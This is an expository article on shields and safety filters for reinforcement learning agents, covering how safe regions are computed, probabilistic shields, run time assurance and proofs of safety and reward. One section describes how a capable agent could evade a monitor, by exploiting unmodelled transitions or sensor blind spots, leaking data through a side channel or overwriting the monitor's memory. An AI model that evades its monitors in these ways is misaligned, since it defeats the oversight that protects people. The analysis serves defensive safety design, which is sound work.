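# Shields for learning agents: what they cost, how agents respond, and when their guarantees hold

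## What a shield is and how it is computed

A shield is a simple program that sits between a learning agent and its environment. The agent proposes an action, and the shield passes it on only if it classes the action as safe. The agent may be a large neural network whose behaviour nobody can predict in every situation, but the shield is small enough for people to check or prove correct, so the safety of the combined system does not have to depend on the agent. The name comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. Control engineers usually say "safety filter", and aerospace engineers use "run time assurance" when a monitor hands control to a backup controller.

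Most agents in this literature use reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent adjusts its policy by trial and error to maximize its total reward over time. The standard mathematical model of such an environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

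An agent learns which actions do harm largely by taking them, which is much less acceptable in a vehicle than in a video game. A penalty in the reward comes only after the harmful action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that even a trained agent making the best choices it knows offers no guarantee of safety. Shielding moves the safety requirement out of the reward and into a separate program, the shield, which stays active while the agent learns and usually afterwards. The learning system behind the shield is the guarded agent.

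### The specification and the model

Designers compute a shield from a specification, which is a formal statement of what must never happen, and a model, which is a simplified description of how the environment can behave. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate both with a 100-litre hot-water tank. The specification requires that the tank never overflow or run dry, and that the inflow valve stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, to limit wear on the valve. In the model, between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. Neither covers the heater, whose energy use depends on the water level in a way the agent has to learn.

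The combined description has 602 states, and the shield computed from it blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The rules imply this limit without stating it, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres can flow in while none flows out.

The shield's model can be far smaller than the environment, because it needs only the features that bear on safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) uses such models for the arcade game Pac-Man and for a warehouse with service robots. The models record where everyone is and whose turn it is, but not which rewards the agent has already collected. Each reward tracked would double the number of states. In the experiments, the safety-relevant part was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model. A shield can therefore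 be computable in an environment where computing the best policy is infeasible.

### Computing the safe region

A shield has to block actions that make reaching a forbidden state unavoidable, as well as those that lead straight into one. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to slow down long before the edge. To find every state from which a forbidden state is unavoidable, the standard method treats the problem as a game between the agent and the environment.

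First, the designers drop all probabilities and treat the environment as an opponent that can choose any outcome the model allows. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a delivery drone on a grid, where the wind may push the drone diagonally off course. If every possible move from a cell could end in a building, the designers count that cell as unsafe, however unlikely the gust.

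Next, the algorithm marks the forbidden states and works backwards. Write D₀ for the set of forbidden states. Each round then builds a larger set from the one before:

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ together with every state in which, for each action of the agent, the opponent has some reply that leads into Dₖ.

D₁ therefore adds the states from which the opponent can force a violation in one step, D₂ adds those from which it can do so in two, and so on. The sets only grow and the model has finitely many states, so eventually a round adds nothing and the algorithm stops. A careful implementation runs in time proportional to the size of the game graph.

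The states left over form the safe region, which game theorists call the winning region and control engineers call a controlled-invariant set. Every state in it has at least one action that keeps the system in the region whatever the opponent does, because any state without one would have been added to the marked set. The shield allows exactly those actions and blocks the rest. An agent that starts in the safe region can stay there forever, provided the real environment behaves only in ways the model includes.

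A shield is sound if it never allows an action that leads out of the safe region, and permissive if it blocks little. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a shield can keep a car parked to be sound or block nothing to be permissive. Solving the game gives the most permissive sound shield, which blocks only actions that could leave the safe region. Alshiekh and colleagues call this property minimum interference. They show that for every action their shield blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which no later choice could rule out a violation once that action was taken.

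### A car and a wall

A car is *d* cells from a wall and travels at speed 0, 1 or 2. At each step the driver changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the car then advances by its new speed. If *d* falls below 0, the car has crashed. Only the driver affects the car's motion, so the opponent in this game has no choices to make.

D₀ contains every state with *d* below 0. In the first round, the algorithm looks for states from which every action leads to D₀ and finds only *d* = 0 at speed 2. Even if the car brakes there, it slows to speed 1 and moves one cell, so *d* becomes −1. At speed 1 and *d* = 0, the car can still brake to a standstill, so the algorithm does not mark that state. In the second round, the algorithm looks for states from which every action leads to a crash or to the newly marked state. It finds none, because a car at speed 2 and *d* = 1 can brake to speed 1 and *d* = 0, and then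 stop. The safe region is therefore *d* ≥ 0 at speeds 0 and 1, and *d* ≥ 1 at speed 2.

If the top speed were 3, the second round would find a new losing state. A car at speed 3 and *d* = 2 that brakes arrives at speed 2 and *d* = 0, where it has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. Each extra unit of speed increases the distance at which a crash becomes unavoidable, and the repeated rounds find that distance for each speed.

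At *d* = 2 the shield treats the possible actions as follows:

| Speed now | Brake (−1) | Hold (0) | Accelerate (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not available | allowed (*d* = 2, speed 0) | allowed (*d* = 1, speed 1) |
| 1 | allowed (*d* = 2, speed 0) | allowed (*d* = 1, speed 1) | **blocked** (*d* = 0, speed 2) |
| 2 | allowed (*d* = 1, speed 1) | **blocked** (*d* = 0, speed 2) | not available |

The shield allows a stationary car to take any action. At speed 1 it blocks accelerating, and at speed 2 it allows only braking. Both blocked actions lead to the same state, in which the car has reached the wall but not yet hit it. A program that checked for collisions only one step ahead would have allowed both.

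### Before or after the agent's choice

Two kinds of shield can use the same safe region. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions before it chooses. At *d* = 2 and speed 1, the car's driver would see only "brake" and "hold". A post-shield checks the action the agent chooses, passes it on if it is safe, and replaces it if it is not. Each replacement is called an override.

A pre-shield leaves the final decision with the learning algorithm, which can pick the best of the safe actions. However, the algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Several popular algorithms have "masked" versions that do this, but others can be awkward to adapt.

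A post-shield requires less of the agent. It can guard an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy, and the agent need not know that the shield exists. But the designer has to decide what to substitute for an unsafe action. The basic construction of Alshiekh and colleagues substitutes an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance. They also describe a version in which the agent ranks several actions by preference and the shield executes the first safe one. If every action on the list is unsafe, the shield picks another. An agent that is still learning also needs a rule for what to record after an override, because the action that earned the reward was not the one it proposed.

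*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert each type of shield into the other. A post-shield becomes a pre-shield by offering the agent exactly those choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. A pre-shield becomes a post-shield by letting every choice on its list pass and replacing any other with a choice among the safest actions. Converting a shield doesn't change what the agent is allowed to do, though what the agent learns may well differ.

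### Shields that tolerate some risk

Treating the environment as an opponent gives the strongest guarantee, but it can make the shield too restrictive to be useful. Suppose the road is icy, so braking can fail and leave the car's speed unchanged. The opponent can then force any moving car into the wall by making braking fail every time. Only the states with speed 0 are safe, so the shield never lets the car start moving.

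Probabilistic shields keep the probabilities in the model and accept a small risk. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines an action as safe if, after taking it, the agent can keep the probability of reaching a forbidden state within a horizon of *h* steps at or below a threshold ε. The horizon might be the length of a mission or the life of a battery. Without one, even a tiny risk at every step eventually adds up to near certainty, and the definition becomes almost as strict as the game. Dynamic programming computes the lowest achievable risk over *h* steps from the risks over *h* − 1 steps, by averaging over each action's possible next states and then taking the smallest average.

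Let each attempt to brake on the icy road fail with probability 0.1, and set ε to 0.05 with a horizon of 20 steps. A car at speed 1 with *d* = 1 crashes only if two attempts in a row fail, which has probability 0.01. At *d* = 2, a standing car may therefore accelerate, and a car at speed 1 may hold its speed but may not accelerate, since that leads to a certain crash. If a car at speed 2 brakes successfully, it reaches speed 1 with *d* = 1 and a remaining risk of 0.01. If braking fails, the crash is certain. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, which exceeds ε, so this state has no safe action. Designers have to provide a fallback for such cases, such as the least risky action available.

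Jansen and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring risk relative to the safest action in each state. Their δ-shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. For the car at *d* = 2 and speed 1, braking carries a risk of 0.001 and holding 0.01, so a δ of 0.05 permits holding and a δ of 0.5 forbids it. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has a move. But when the safest action has zero risk, any positive δ blocks every action that carries risk. A standing car can stay put at no risk, so the shield blocks it from starting, which carries a risk of 0.01. Heck and colleagues also use an additive version in their experiments.

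Both kinds of probabilistic shield evaluate one action at a time, which does not limit the risk of a whole run. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a small decision process in which the probability of reaching a forbidden state must stay below 0.1 over four steps. Any policy that takes a risky action B at most once meets the limit. The shield allows B at the first step because the agent could act safely from then on, and it allows B again at the second step for the same reason. The agent can therefore take B every time and exceed the limit.

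One remedy is for the shield to track a violation budget, which is the probability of breaking the specification that the agent is still allowed for the rest of the run, and to block B once that budget is used up. Such a shield has to remember the history of the run, whereas an ordinary one looks only at the current state. It is harder to compute, and it can block an action because of a risk the agent took earlier, even if no violation followed. The survey prefers the simpler definition despite its weakness. Heck and colleagues instead build shields that read the whole history, because the standard ones do not limit the total risk.

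### Run time assurance

Aircraft, spacecraft and robots have positions and speeds that vary continuously, so nobody can list their states one by one. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain how engineers carry the same idea over, and their running example is also a car and a wall. The car can accelerate or brake at a rate of up to 1. It needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop from speed *v*, so the safe region consists of all states in which the wall is at least that far away. Between the safe region and the crash lies a band of states in which the car has hit nothing yet and can no longer avoid it. (At speed 2 the stopping distance is 2, against one cell in the toy version, where the car sheds speed before it moves.)

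Once the engineers know the safe region, they can intervene in two ways. The first is to switch controllers. A monitor predicts the state that the main controller's command would produce. If that state lies in the safe region, the command goes through. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over. The backup is usually crude, such as full braking. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) place such filters between a neural network and a simulated vehicle during training. They note that the backup is usually less efficient at the task than the main controller.

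The alternative is to make the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. The filter solves a small optimisation problem at every instant:

choose the command *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*_desired‖², subject to *a*(*x*)·*u* + *b*(*x*) ≥ 0.

Here *x* is the current state and *u*_desired is the main controller's command. The inequality is a barrier constraint, which requires that the system not cross the boundary of the safe region. A system with several safety requirements has several such constraints. A command that already satisfies all of them passes unchanged. Engineers call this method active set invariance filtering.

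Suppose the toy car is at *d* = 2 and speed 1, and the agent asks to accelerate. A switching filter with full braking as its backup brings the car to a halt. A filter that makes the smallest correction holds the speed at 1, which is also safe and closer to what the agent requested, but it needs more computation and a model that supplies derivatives. Switching is simpler but can be abrupt, and a system near the boundary may flip back and forth between controllers, a problem called chatter. A latched design reduces chatter by keeping the backup in control until some release condition holds, for example until an aircraft is on a course that clears the ground. An unlatched design returns control to the agent as soon as the danger has passed.

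Both methods need a way to tell whether a state is safe. An explicit filter uses a formula for the safe region, worked out in advance, like the stopping distance above. For a complicated machine, such a formula may be too hard to find, or so cautious that it rules out much of what the machine could safely do. An implicit filter simulates the backup controller from the state in question and checks that the simulated path avoids danger and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a standstill or a holding circle. It handles complicated systems and changing surroundings better, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the longer the simulated path, the more noise can spoil the prediction. The backup controller need not be reliable, because if it fails to find a new safe path, the system can follow the last one it found.

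### Where the idea comes from

The earliest precursor of shielding is supervisory control. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) studied systems that generate sequences of events. A supervisor watches the sequence and can disable some kinds of event, but it cannot prevent others or force any to occur. They reduced the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable set of event sequences within the set that the rules permit. Seeking the largest set reflects the same aim of permissiveness that researchers applied to shields decades later. A pre-shield is a supervisor in nearly this sense, since it removes actions from the agent's list and forces none.

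Engineers came to the idea while looking for a safe way to upgrade control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop the plant. Majority voting among identical computers did not help, because upgrading a minority had no effect and a bug in an upgraded majority brought down the system. The paper's Simplex architecture allows controllers to behave differently as long as they meet the same safety requirements, and it tolerates errors in the new controller.

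Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. The program has a fast sorting routine that cannot be verified and a slow one that has been proved correct. A small verified component lets the fast routine rearrange items but never add, change or delete them, and then checks whether the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast routine runs out of time, the slow routine sorts the items. The output is therefore always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast routine. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, where a sophisticated controller flies the aircraft and should keep it within the range that a simpler controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, can stabilise.

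*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the word "shield" in work on hardware too complex to verify. One of its examples is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. However complex the controller is, the two roads must never have green at once, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The method computes a circuit, the shield, that corrects the controller's output when it breaks one of these rules and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The method doesn't need to know how the controller works internally, so the same shield fits any design of the controller, including one from a supplier who keeps the source code secret.

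That independence suits neural networks, and within three years two groups had applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the safety game and introduced the two positions of the shield, which they called preemptive and post-posed. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, started from theorem proving. They model a physical system as a program with differential equations and use a proof assistant to show that a certain set of control choices is safe in that model. Two monitors derived from the proof then run alongside the agent. The controller monitor tests whether a proposed action is among the proven choices, and the model monitor tests whether the last observed transition agrees with the equations. The agent may choose only proven actions unless the transition disagrees with the equations, in which case the proof no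 longer applies and the agent may take any action. Most shields have no model monitor and keep blocking actions based on their model even when it is wrong.

### What the construction leaves open

The algorithm determines which actions are safe in the model, but not how well a shielded agent performs. Blocking actions can rule out the best policy, but it can also spare the agent a great deal of useless exploration. The first empirical question is therefore whether a shield lowers or raises reward, and by how much.

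An agent that trains behind a shield may never learn why certain actions are bad, and may come to behave safely and well only while the shield is active. This is called dependence. The agent may also learn to get around the shield by finding behaviour that passes every check but still does what the designers wanted to prevent.

Finally, the guarantee holds within the shield's model. The car's shield models speed and distance. If the real car can also swerve, or the wall can move, some of the agent's actions may have consequences that the calculation did not include, and it takes evidence from outside the model to find out how much of the guarantee still holds.

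## What the safety proofs guarantee and what they assume

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded system can reach a forbidden state only if the environment has already done something that the shield's model excludes. The steps of their short proof show where this guarantee can fail.

### The correctness argument

The proof tracks whether a run has broken the specification and whether the environment has stayed within the model. The agent's side wins the safety game if the specification stays intact or if the environment contradicts the model. Without the second condition, the shield would have to handle a water tank that can fill at any speed, which no shield could do. Every state in the safe region has an action that keeps the run in the region, and the shield allows only such actions, so by induction a run that starts in the region never leaves it. The region contains no state in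 which the specification has been broken but the environment has stayed within the model, so a violation can occur only if the model was wrong.

In the water-tank example, the shield allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres. If water flowed in at 3 litres per second instead of the permitted 2, the tank would hold 102 litres after three seconds and overflow. The theorem would stop applying after the first second, when the rise of 3 litres contradicted the model. A shield built exactly as described would then stop blocking any actions, because it counts every state in which the environment has contradicted the model as won. Fulton and Platzer's design does the same.

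### Why the proof needs no model of the agent

The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions that the environment, the shield and the agent can produce together. In the theorem, the agent only proposes actions, and the proof does not depend on how it chooses them.

Suppose an agent tries to crash the toy car from the previous section by always proposing the highest speed available. From a standstill at *d* = 5, the car reaches speed 1 at *d* = 4 and speed 2 at *d* = 2. The agent then proposes to hold that speed, which would bring the car to the wall too fast to stop, so the shield brakes instead. At *d* = 1 and speed 1, the agent proposes to accelerate into the wall, and the shield again substitutes a safe action. The car stops in front of the wall or one cell away from it, and the shield blocks any later move that would lead to a crash. The induction covers every sequence of proposals,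 including any that a cleverer agent might choose.

Tests of the agent itself give weaker assurance, because they cover only the behaviour that the testers elicited, and further training can change that behaviour. A shield's guarantee holds from the first step of training, while the policy is still changing, and it doesn't weaken merely because the agent gets better at planning.

### How a more capable agent can still matter

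The proof does not depend on how well the agent chooses among the modelled actions. It does rest on six assumptions, and a more capable agent may be able to affect the world in ways that make any of them false.

The guarantee holds only if the run starts in the safe region. If someone switches on the shield when the toy car is at *d* = 0 and speed 2, every available action leads to a crash. This matters most when a shield is active only part of the time. If a car's shield works on public roads but not on private land, an agent could join the road too fast for any braking to prevent a crash.

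The model also has to include every transition that can really happen. It may include behaviour that never occurs, which only makes the shield more restrictive. Suppose the model leaves out a pressure surge that pushes the inflow above 2 litres per second when the tank's valve is opened and closed in a certain rhythm. A simple agent might never find that rhythm, but a better one could if the surge earned reward.

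Collecting data does not fully solve this problem because no number of samples can prove a transition impossible, as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate transition probabilities from samples. If an outcome never occurs in 20,000 trials, their 95% confidence interval for its probability still extends to about 0.00018. To rule out unseen transitions, they have to assume that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. Robust shields of this kind tolerate errors in the probabilities, but they still need such an assumption or a complete list of the possible transitions.

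Even a perfect model is of little use if the shield's reading of the current state is wrong. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. A robot whose depth camera does not register glass might learn to drive at a glass door as a short cut. The shield would allow every step because its readings show a clear path. Readings can also be correct but late. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extends shields to delayed observations and tests them in a driving simulator. Such a shield has to account for everything that may have happened since the last reading.

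Every action with consequences must pass through the shield. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that stop a program before it breaks a rule. One example rule forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states, but it works only if its designers have identified every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be hidden deep in the system. A program that is good at finding them could encode what it has read in the names of new files, which a backup service then copies to another computer. The monitor must also be protected from the program, which could otherwise disable it by overwriting its memory.

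The specification has to list every harm the shield should prevent. If a delivery drone's specification forbids only collisions, its shield will not stop it from hovering outside bedroom windows. The more an agent can do, the more outcomes it can cause that nobody thought to list. Some harms cannot be expressed in such a specification, because no single run reveals them. For example, whether secret data influence a program's output depends on what the output would have been with different data. Schneider concludes that a monitor can prevent such leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a file.

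Finally, the shield has to respond in time. The safety game is turn-based, so the environment doesn't change while the shield computes, but a real car keeps moving. If the toy car is at *d* = 2 and speed 2 and the shield responds one step late, the car is already at *d* = 0 and speed 2 and can no longer avoid the wall. Looking up an action in a precomputed table is fast. Filters that simulate a backup controller before each command take longer, and an agent could learn to seek out complicated situations where the simulation is slow.

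### Why a limit on each step does not limit the whole run

The common kind of probabilistic shield has a further weakness, which remains even if all six assumptions hold. In the survey's example, such a shield allows the risky action B at every step, although the risk over four steps must not exceed 0.1. Suppose that B leads to a forbidden state with probability 0.1 and that a safe action A is always available. An agent that takes B four times running then reaches a forbidden state with probability

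1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344,

which is more than three times the limit. With 22 steps, the probability would be about 0.9.

Unlike the absolute guarantee, these totals depend on the agent. An agent that chooses between A and B by tossing a coin has a total risk of 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.19, and one that always takes A has no risk. If B earns more reward, an agent that learns well will learn to always take B, which is the worst case. A more competent agent can therefore make the combined system less safe, even when every assumption about the model, the sensors and the specification holds.

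Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy. Keeping the total over four steps at 0.1 would require the same threshold of about 0.026 at every step. The shield would then never allow B, even though taking B once is within the intended limit.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) makes the same criticism of the shield of Jansen and colleagues, that it gives no formal guarantee for the policy the agent ends up with and may violate safety in practice. The design is still standard. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical shield as one that allows any action after which the agent can still act safely. The software presented in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also computes a risk for every state-action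 pair and compares it with a threshold. In a slippery grid world with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, a few violations remained. Any shield that tolerates some risk will allow some violations, so this result alone does not show that the agents exceeded the intended total.

### The violation budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall solve the problem by adding the remaining risk to the state. For each state *s*, they first compute β(*s*), an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a forbidden state from *s*. In a forbidden state, β is 1. The agent then learns in an enlarged process whose states are pairs (*s*, *q*), where *q* is the violation budget (called a "safety level" in the 2025 paper). The run starts with *q* = *p*, the limit for the whole run.

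At each step, the agent chooses an action *a* and also a budget α(*s*′) for every state *s*′ that might come next. The shield allows the choice if it meets two conditions:

- Σ P(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · α(*s*′) ≤ *q*, where P(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that *a* leads from *s* to *s*′ and the sum runs over all next states;
- α(*s*′) ≥ β(*s*′) for every next state *s*′.

The first condition means the budget cannot grow on average. The second means the agent must always keep enough budget to cover the risk it can no longer avoid. In a forbidden state, this requires a budget of 1.

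The safety theorem holds because the expected budget never rises above its starting value *p*, and every run that reaches a forbidden state has a budget of 1 when it gets there. The probability of such runs therefore cannot exceed *p*. The theorem applies to every policy the agent might learn in the enlarged process, so the guarantee is again independent of the agent.

Applied to action B with a budget of 0.1, the first condition becomes

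0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × α ≤ 0.1,

where α is the budget that remains if the agent survives. The only solution is α = 0. At the next step B would require 0.1 + 0.9 × α ≤ 0, which is impossible, so the shield allows only A from then on. Since A carries no risk, the agent can also save its budget and take B later, but it can take B only once. With a budget of 0.19 it could take B twice, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the total risk would be exactly 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The method also covers random choices, so an agent with a budget of 0.05 may toss a coin between A and B once.

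When an action can lead to several states, the agent decides how to divide the budget among them. It can keep more for states where taking a risk later would bring a large reward.

The guarantee requires β to be a true upper bound. Value iteration, the usual method for computing such probabilities, approaches the correct value from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too low, and the shield would allow too much. The experiments therefore use interval iteration, a variant that bounds the error from both sides. The shielding method also needs the transition probabilities of the safety-relevant part of the environment. The extra choices may slow down learning.

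The robust version from 2026, which introduced the term "violation budget", replaces the sum in the first condition with its worst value over all transition probabilities consistent with the data. *ProSh* (2025) uses no model, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a learned component estimates risk, and its theoretical results focus on deterministic environments.

### What a monitor can enforce

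The proofs so far concern safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. Schneider shows that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has no information about other runs or about the future of the current one. It must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, and it cannot allow a violation on the chance that later steps will make up for it. Together, these requirements define a safety property, in which every violation is visible in some finite beginning of the run and no continuation can repair it.

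A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. A drone that must eventually deliver its parcel has not broken that rule however long it has circled, because it could still deliver. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has received a payment from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it. Similarly, a car that never moves satisfies every rule against collisions.

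Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, because a violation becomes final once the deadline passes. A monitor that can only stop a program may still be unable to enforce the property, because it cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. The monitor can prevent a violation only if it occurs at an action of the first kind. For example, it can enforce a rule against logging in within three time units of a failure by blocking the login, but it cannot enforce a rule that the system must answer every request within three time units, because the passage of time causes the violation.

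Shields can enforce many deadlines that such monitors cannot, because they have a model of the environment and can choose actions as well as block them. The designers include the remaining time in the state and solve the game as usual. The shield then steers the drone towards its target while there is still time to arrive, if the run started early enough. The survey lists "reach the target within 30 minutes" among the safety properties that a shield can enforce.

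Software monitors can gain similar powers. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions, let the program continue as if they had happened, and release them once the series is complete and valid. This is enough to enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties, such as a rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. But the method fails when the program needs an action's effects immediately. For example, a monitor cannot hold back an email while the program waits for a reply to it. Similarly, a vehicle's monitor cannot hold back a turn of the wheel and carry it out later.

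What a monitor can enforce depends partly on how engineers connect it to the system. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) gives two examples from data protection. A monitor can prevent the use of personal data if the system asks for permission before each use, and it can have data deleted by a deadline if the system provides a deletion command. Memory is another limit. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) reports that some properties are enforceable in theory but would require an infeasible amount of memory.

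Safety properties also make monitors easier to combine. If several monitors can each stop a program, the program obeys all their rules at once. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) notes that such combinations fail for more general properties. Combining shields takes more care even with safety properties, because shields must always leave the agent an action. One shield might require a car to keep moving, while another forbids it to hit a wall. Each rule is enforceable on its own, but on a dead-end road no action satisfies both for long, so the designers have to solve a single game for the combined specification.

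The survey describes a partial solution for liveness without a deadline. A shield can block every action that would make the goal permanently unreachable, such as one that drains the drone's battery too far from its destination. The drone will then arrive eventually if it keeps trying all the remaining actions from time to time, as many learning agents do while they explore. Unlike the safety proof, this argument assumes that the agent keeps exploring, and an agent that stops may circle forever.

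Without that assumption, the shield has to push the agent towards the goal, and the right time to do so is hard to determine. If it intervenes early, it may override an agent that was about to reach the goal anyway. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) address this with a shield for agents that choose actions at random according to learned probabilities. They compute in advance which moves the agent must keep making to progress, and the shield raises the probability of those moves. An operator can adjust the strength of this effect during a run, for example when a robot's battery is low and it needs to reach a charging station soon. The calculation requires a map of the possible transitions, but not their probabilities.

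Liveness can also require stronger assumptions about the environment, since a drone cannot arrive if the wind always blows it back. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, 2025) uses specifications that cover both safety and liveness, with explicit assumptions about the environment. When the system detects that one of these assumptions has failed, it automatically repairs the specification, weakening the goals only when necessary and as little as possible.

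## Proofs about how much reward a shield costs

The proofs in the previous section concern safety, not reward. Researchers disagree about whether shielding must reduce reward. Jansen and colleagues warned in 2018 that it may restrict exploration and lead to worse policies. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call it a misconception that enforcing safety inevitably limits performance. Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different losses as one.

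### Three gaps

Suppose the toy car earns 10 points for ramming the wall, 6 for stopping right at it, 4 for stopping one cell short and 1 for stopping anywhere else. Its shield keeps it at least one cell from the wall, and after training it stops three cells short. The car earns 1 point, while the best policy without any rules would earn 10. The missing 9 points have three sources:

- The **specification cost** is 4 points. The best policy of all earns 10, and the best policy that never crashes earns 6.
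- The **caution cost** is 2 points. The best safe policy earns 6, and the best policy that this shield allows earns 4.
- The **training shortfall** is 3 points. The shield allows a policy that earns 4, and training found one that earns 1.

Only a different specification can reduce the specification cost. A more permissive shield can reduce the caution cost, and better or longer training can reduce the shortfall. If the shield is sound, none of the three can be negative.

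Experiments usually compare two trained agents, one with a shield and one without. Training leaves both agents short of the most reward they could earn, and the unshielded agent's shortfall may be larger. The shielded agent can therefore earn more reward, even though a shield only removes options.

The same loss of reward can be a specification cost or a caution cost, depending on how much risk the designers accept. In a demonstration with the delivery drone from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield that allows no risk sends the drone around a building, and the drone earns less reward than it does with shields that allow a risk of 0.03 or 0.05 over 20 steps. The lost reward is a specification cost if the specification rules out any risk. If the specification tolerates a risk of 0.03, the loss is a caution cost, which a better shield would avoid.

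### The theorem of Oh and colleagues

Oh and colleagues consider an agent that maximises discounted reward, where a reward *t* steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Some states are failures, and a policy is acceptable only if its probability of ever reaching one is zero. The benchmark is the best acceptable policy. Ω* is the safe region, and A_safe(*s*) is the set of actions that are certain to keep the system in Ω* from state *s*.

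A perfect filter is a function φ that takes a state *s* in Ω* and a proposed action *a*, and returns the action to execute. It has two properties:

- φ(*s*, *a*) belongs to A_safe(*s*) for every action *a*;
- φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* for every action *a* in A_safe(*s*).

In other words, φ is the most permissive sound shield, built as a post-shield.

The filtered decision process treats this filter as part of the environment. Its states are those of Ω*. The agent may propose any action, but proposing *a* has the consequences of φ(*s*, *a*):

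P_φ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = P(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*), *s*′) and r_φ(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)).

The agent needs no information about the filter. From its point of view, some actions simply have the same effects as others.

The theorem rests on four assumptions. The safe region is not empty, and every training run starts in it. The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded. A perfect filter exists, and it does not change either. The last assumption is a set of technical conditions that make the probabilities well defined in continuous spaces. Three conclusions follow:

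1. **Safety.** Whatever policies the agent tries during training, the system never leaves the safe region.
2. **Convergence.** A learning algorithm that converges on discounted decision processes with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process.
3. **Optimality.** Suppose a policy comes within η of the best achievable value from every state of the filtered process. If the agent then runs this policy through the same filter in the original process, it is safe and comes within η of the best safe policy.

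### Why the theorem holds

Safety follows from the same induction as in the previous section. The filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process, so existing convergence proofs apply if their conditions hold. One such condition is that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

The argument for optimality compares two maxima. In the original process, the value V(*s*) of the best safe policy satisfies

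V(*s*) = max [ r(*s*, *a*) + γ · E V(*s*′) ], taken over all *a* in A_safe(*s*),

where E V(*s*′) is the expected value of the next state. In the filtered process, the maximum runs over all actions, with φ(*s*, *a*) in place of *a*. But φ maps the full set of actions onto exactly A_safe(*s*), because it always returns a safe action and returns every safe action unchanged. Both maxima therefore run over the same values. Since γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best value is the same in both processes.

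When the toy car is at *d* = 2 and speed 1, the exact shield blocks accelerating. Suppose the shield substitutes holding the speed, and that braking has a value of 3 and holding has a value of 5. The agent then learns that accelerating also has a value of 5, so the maximum over the three actions is still 5.

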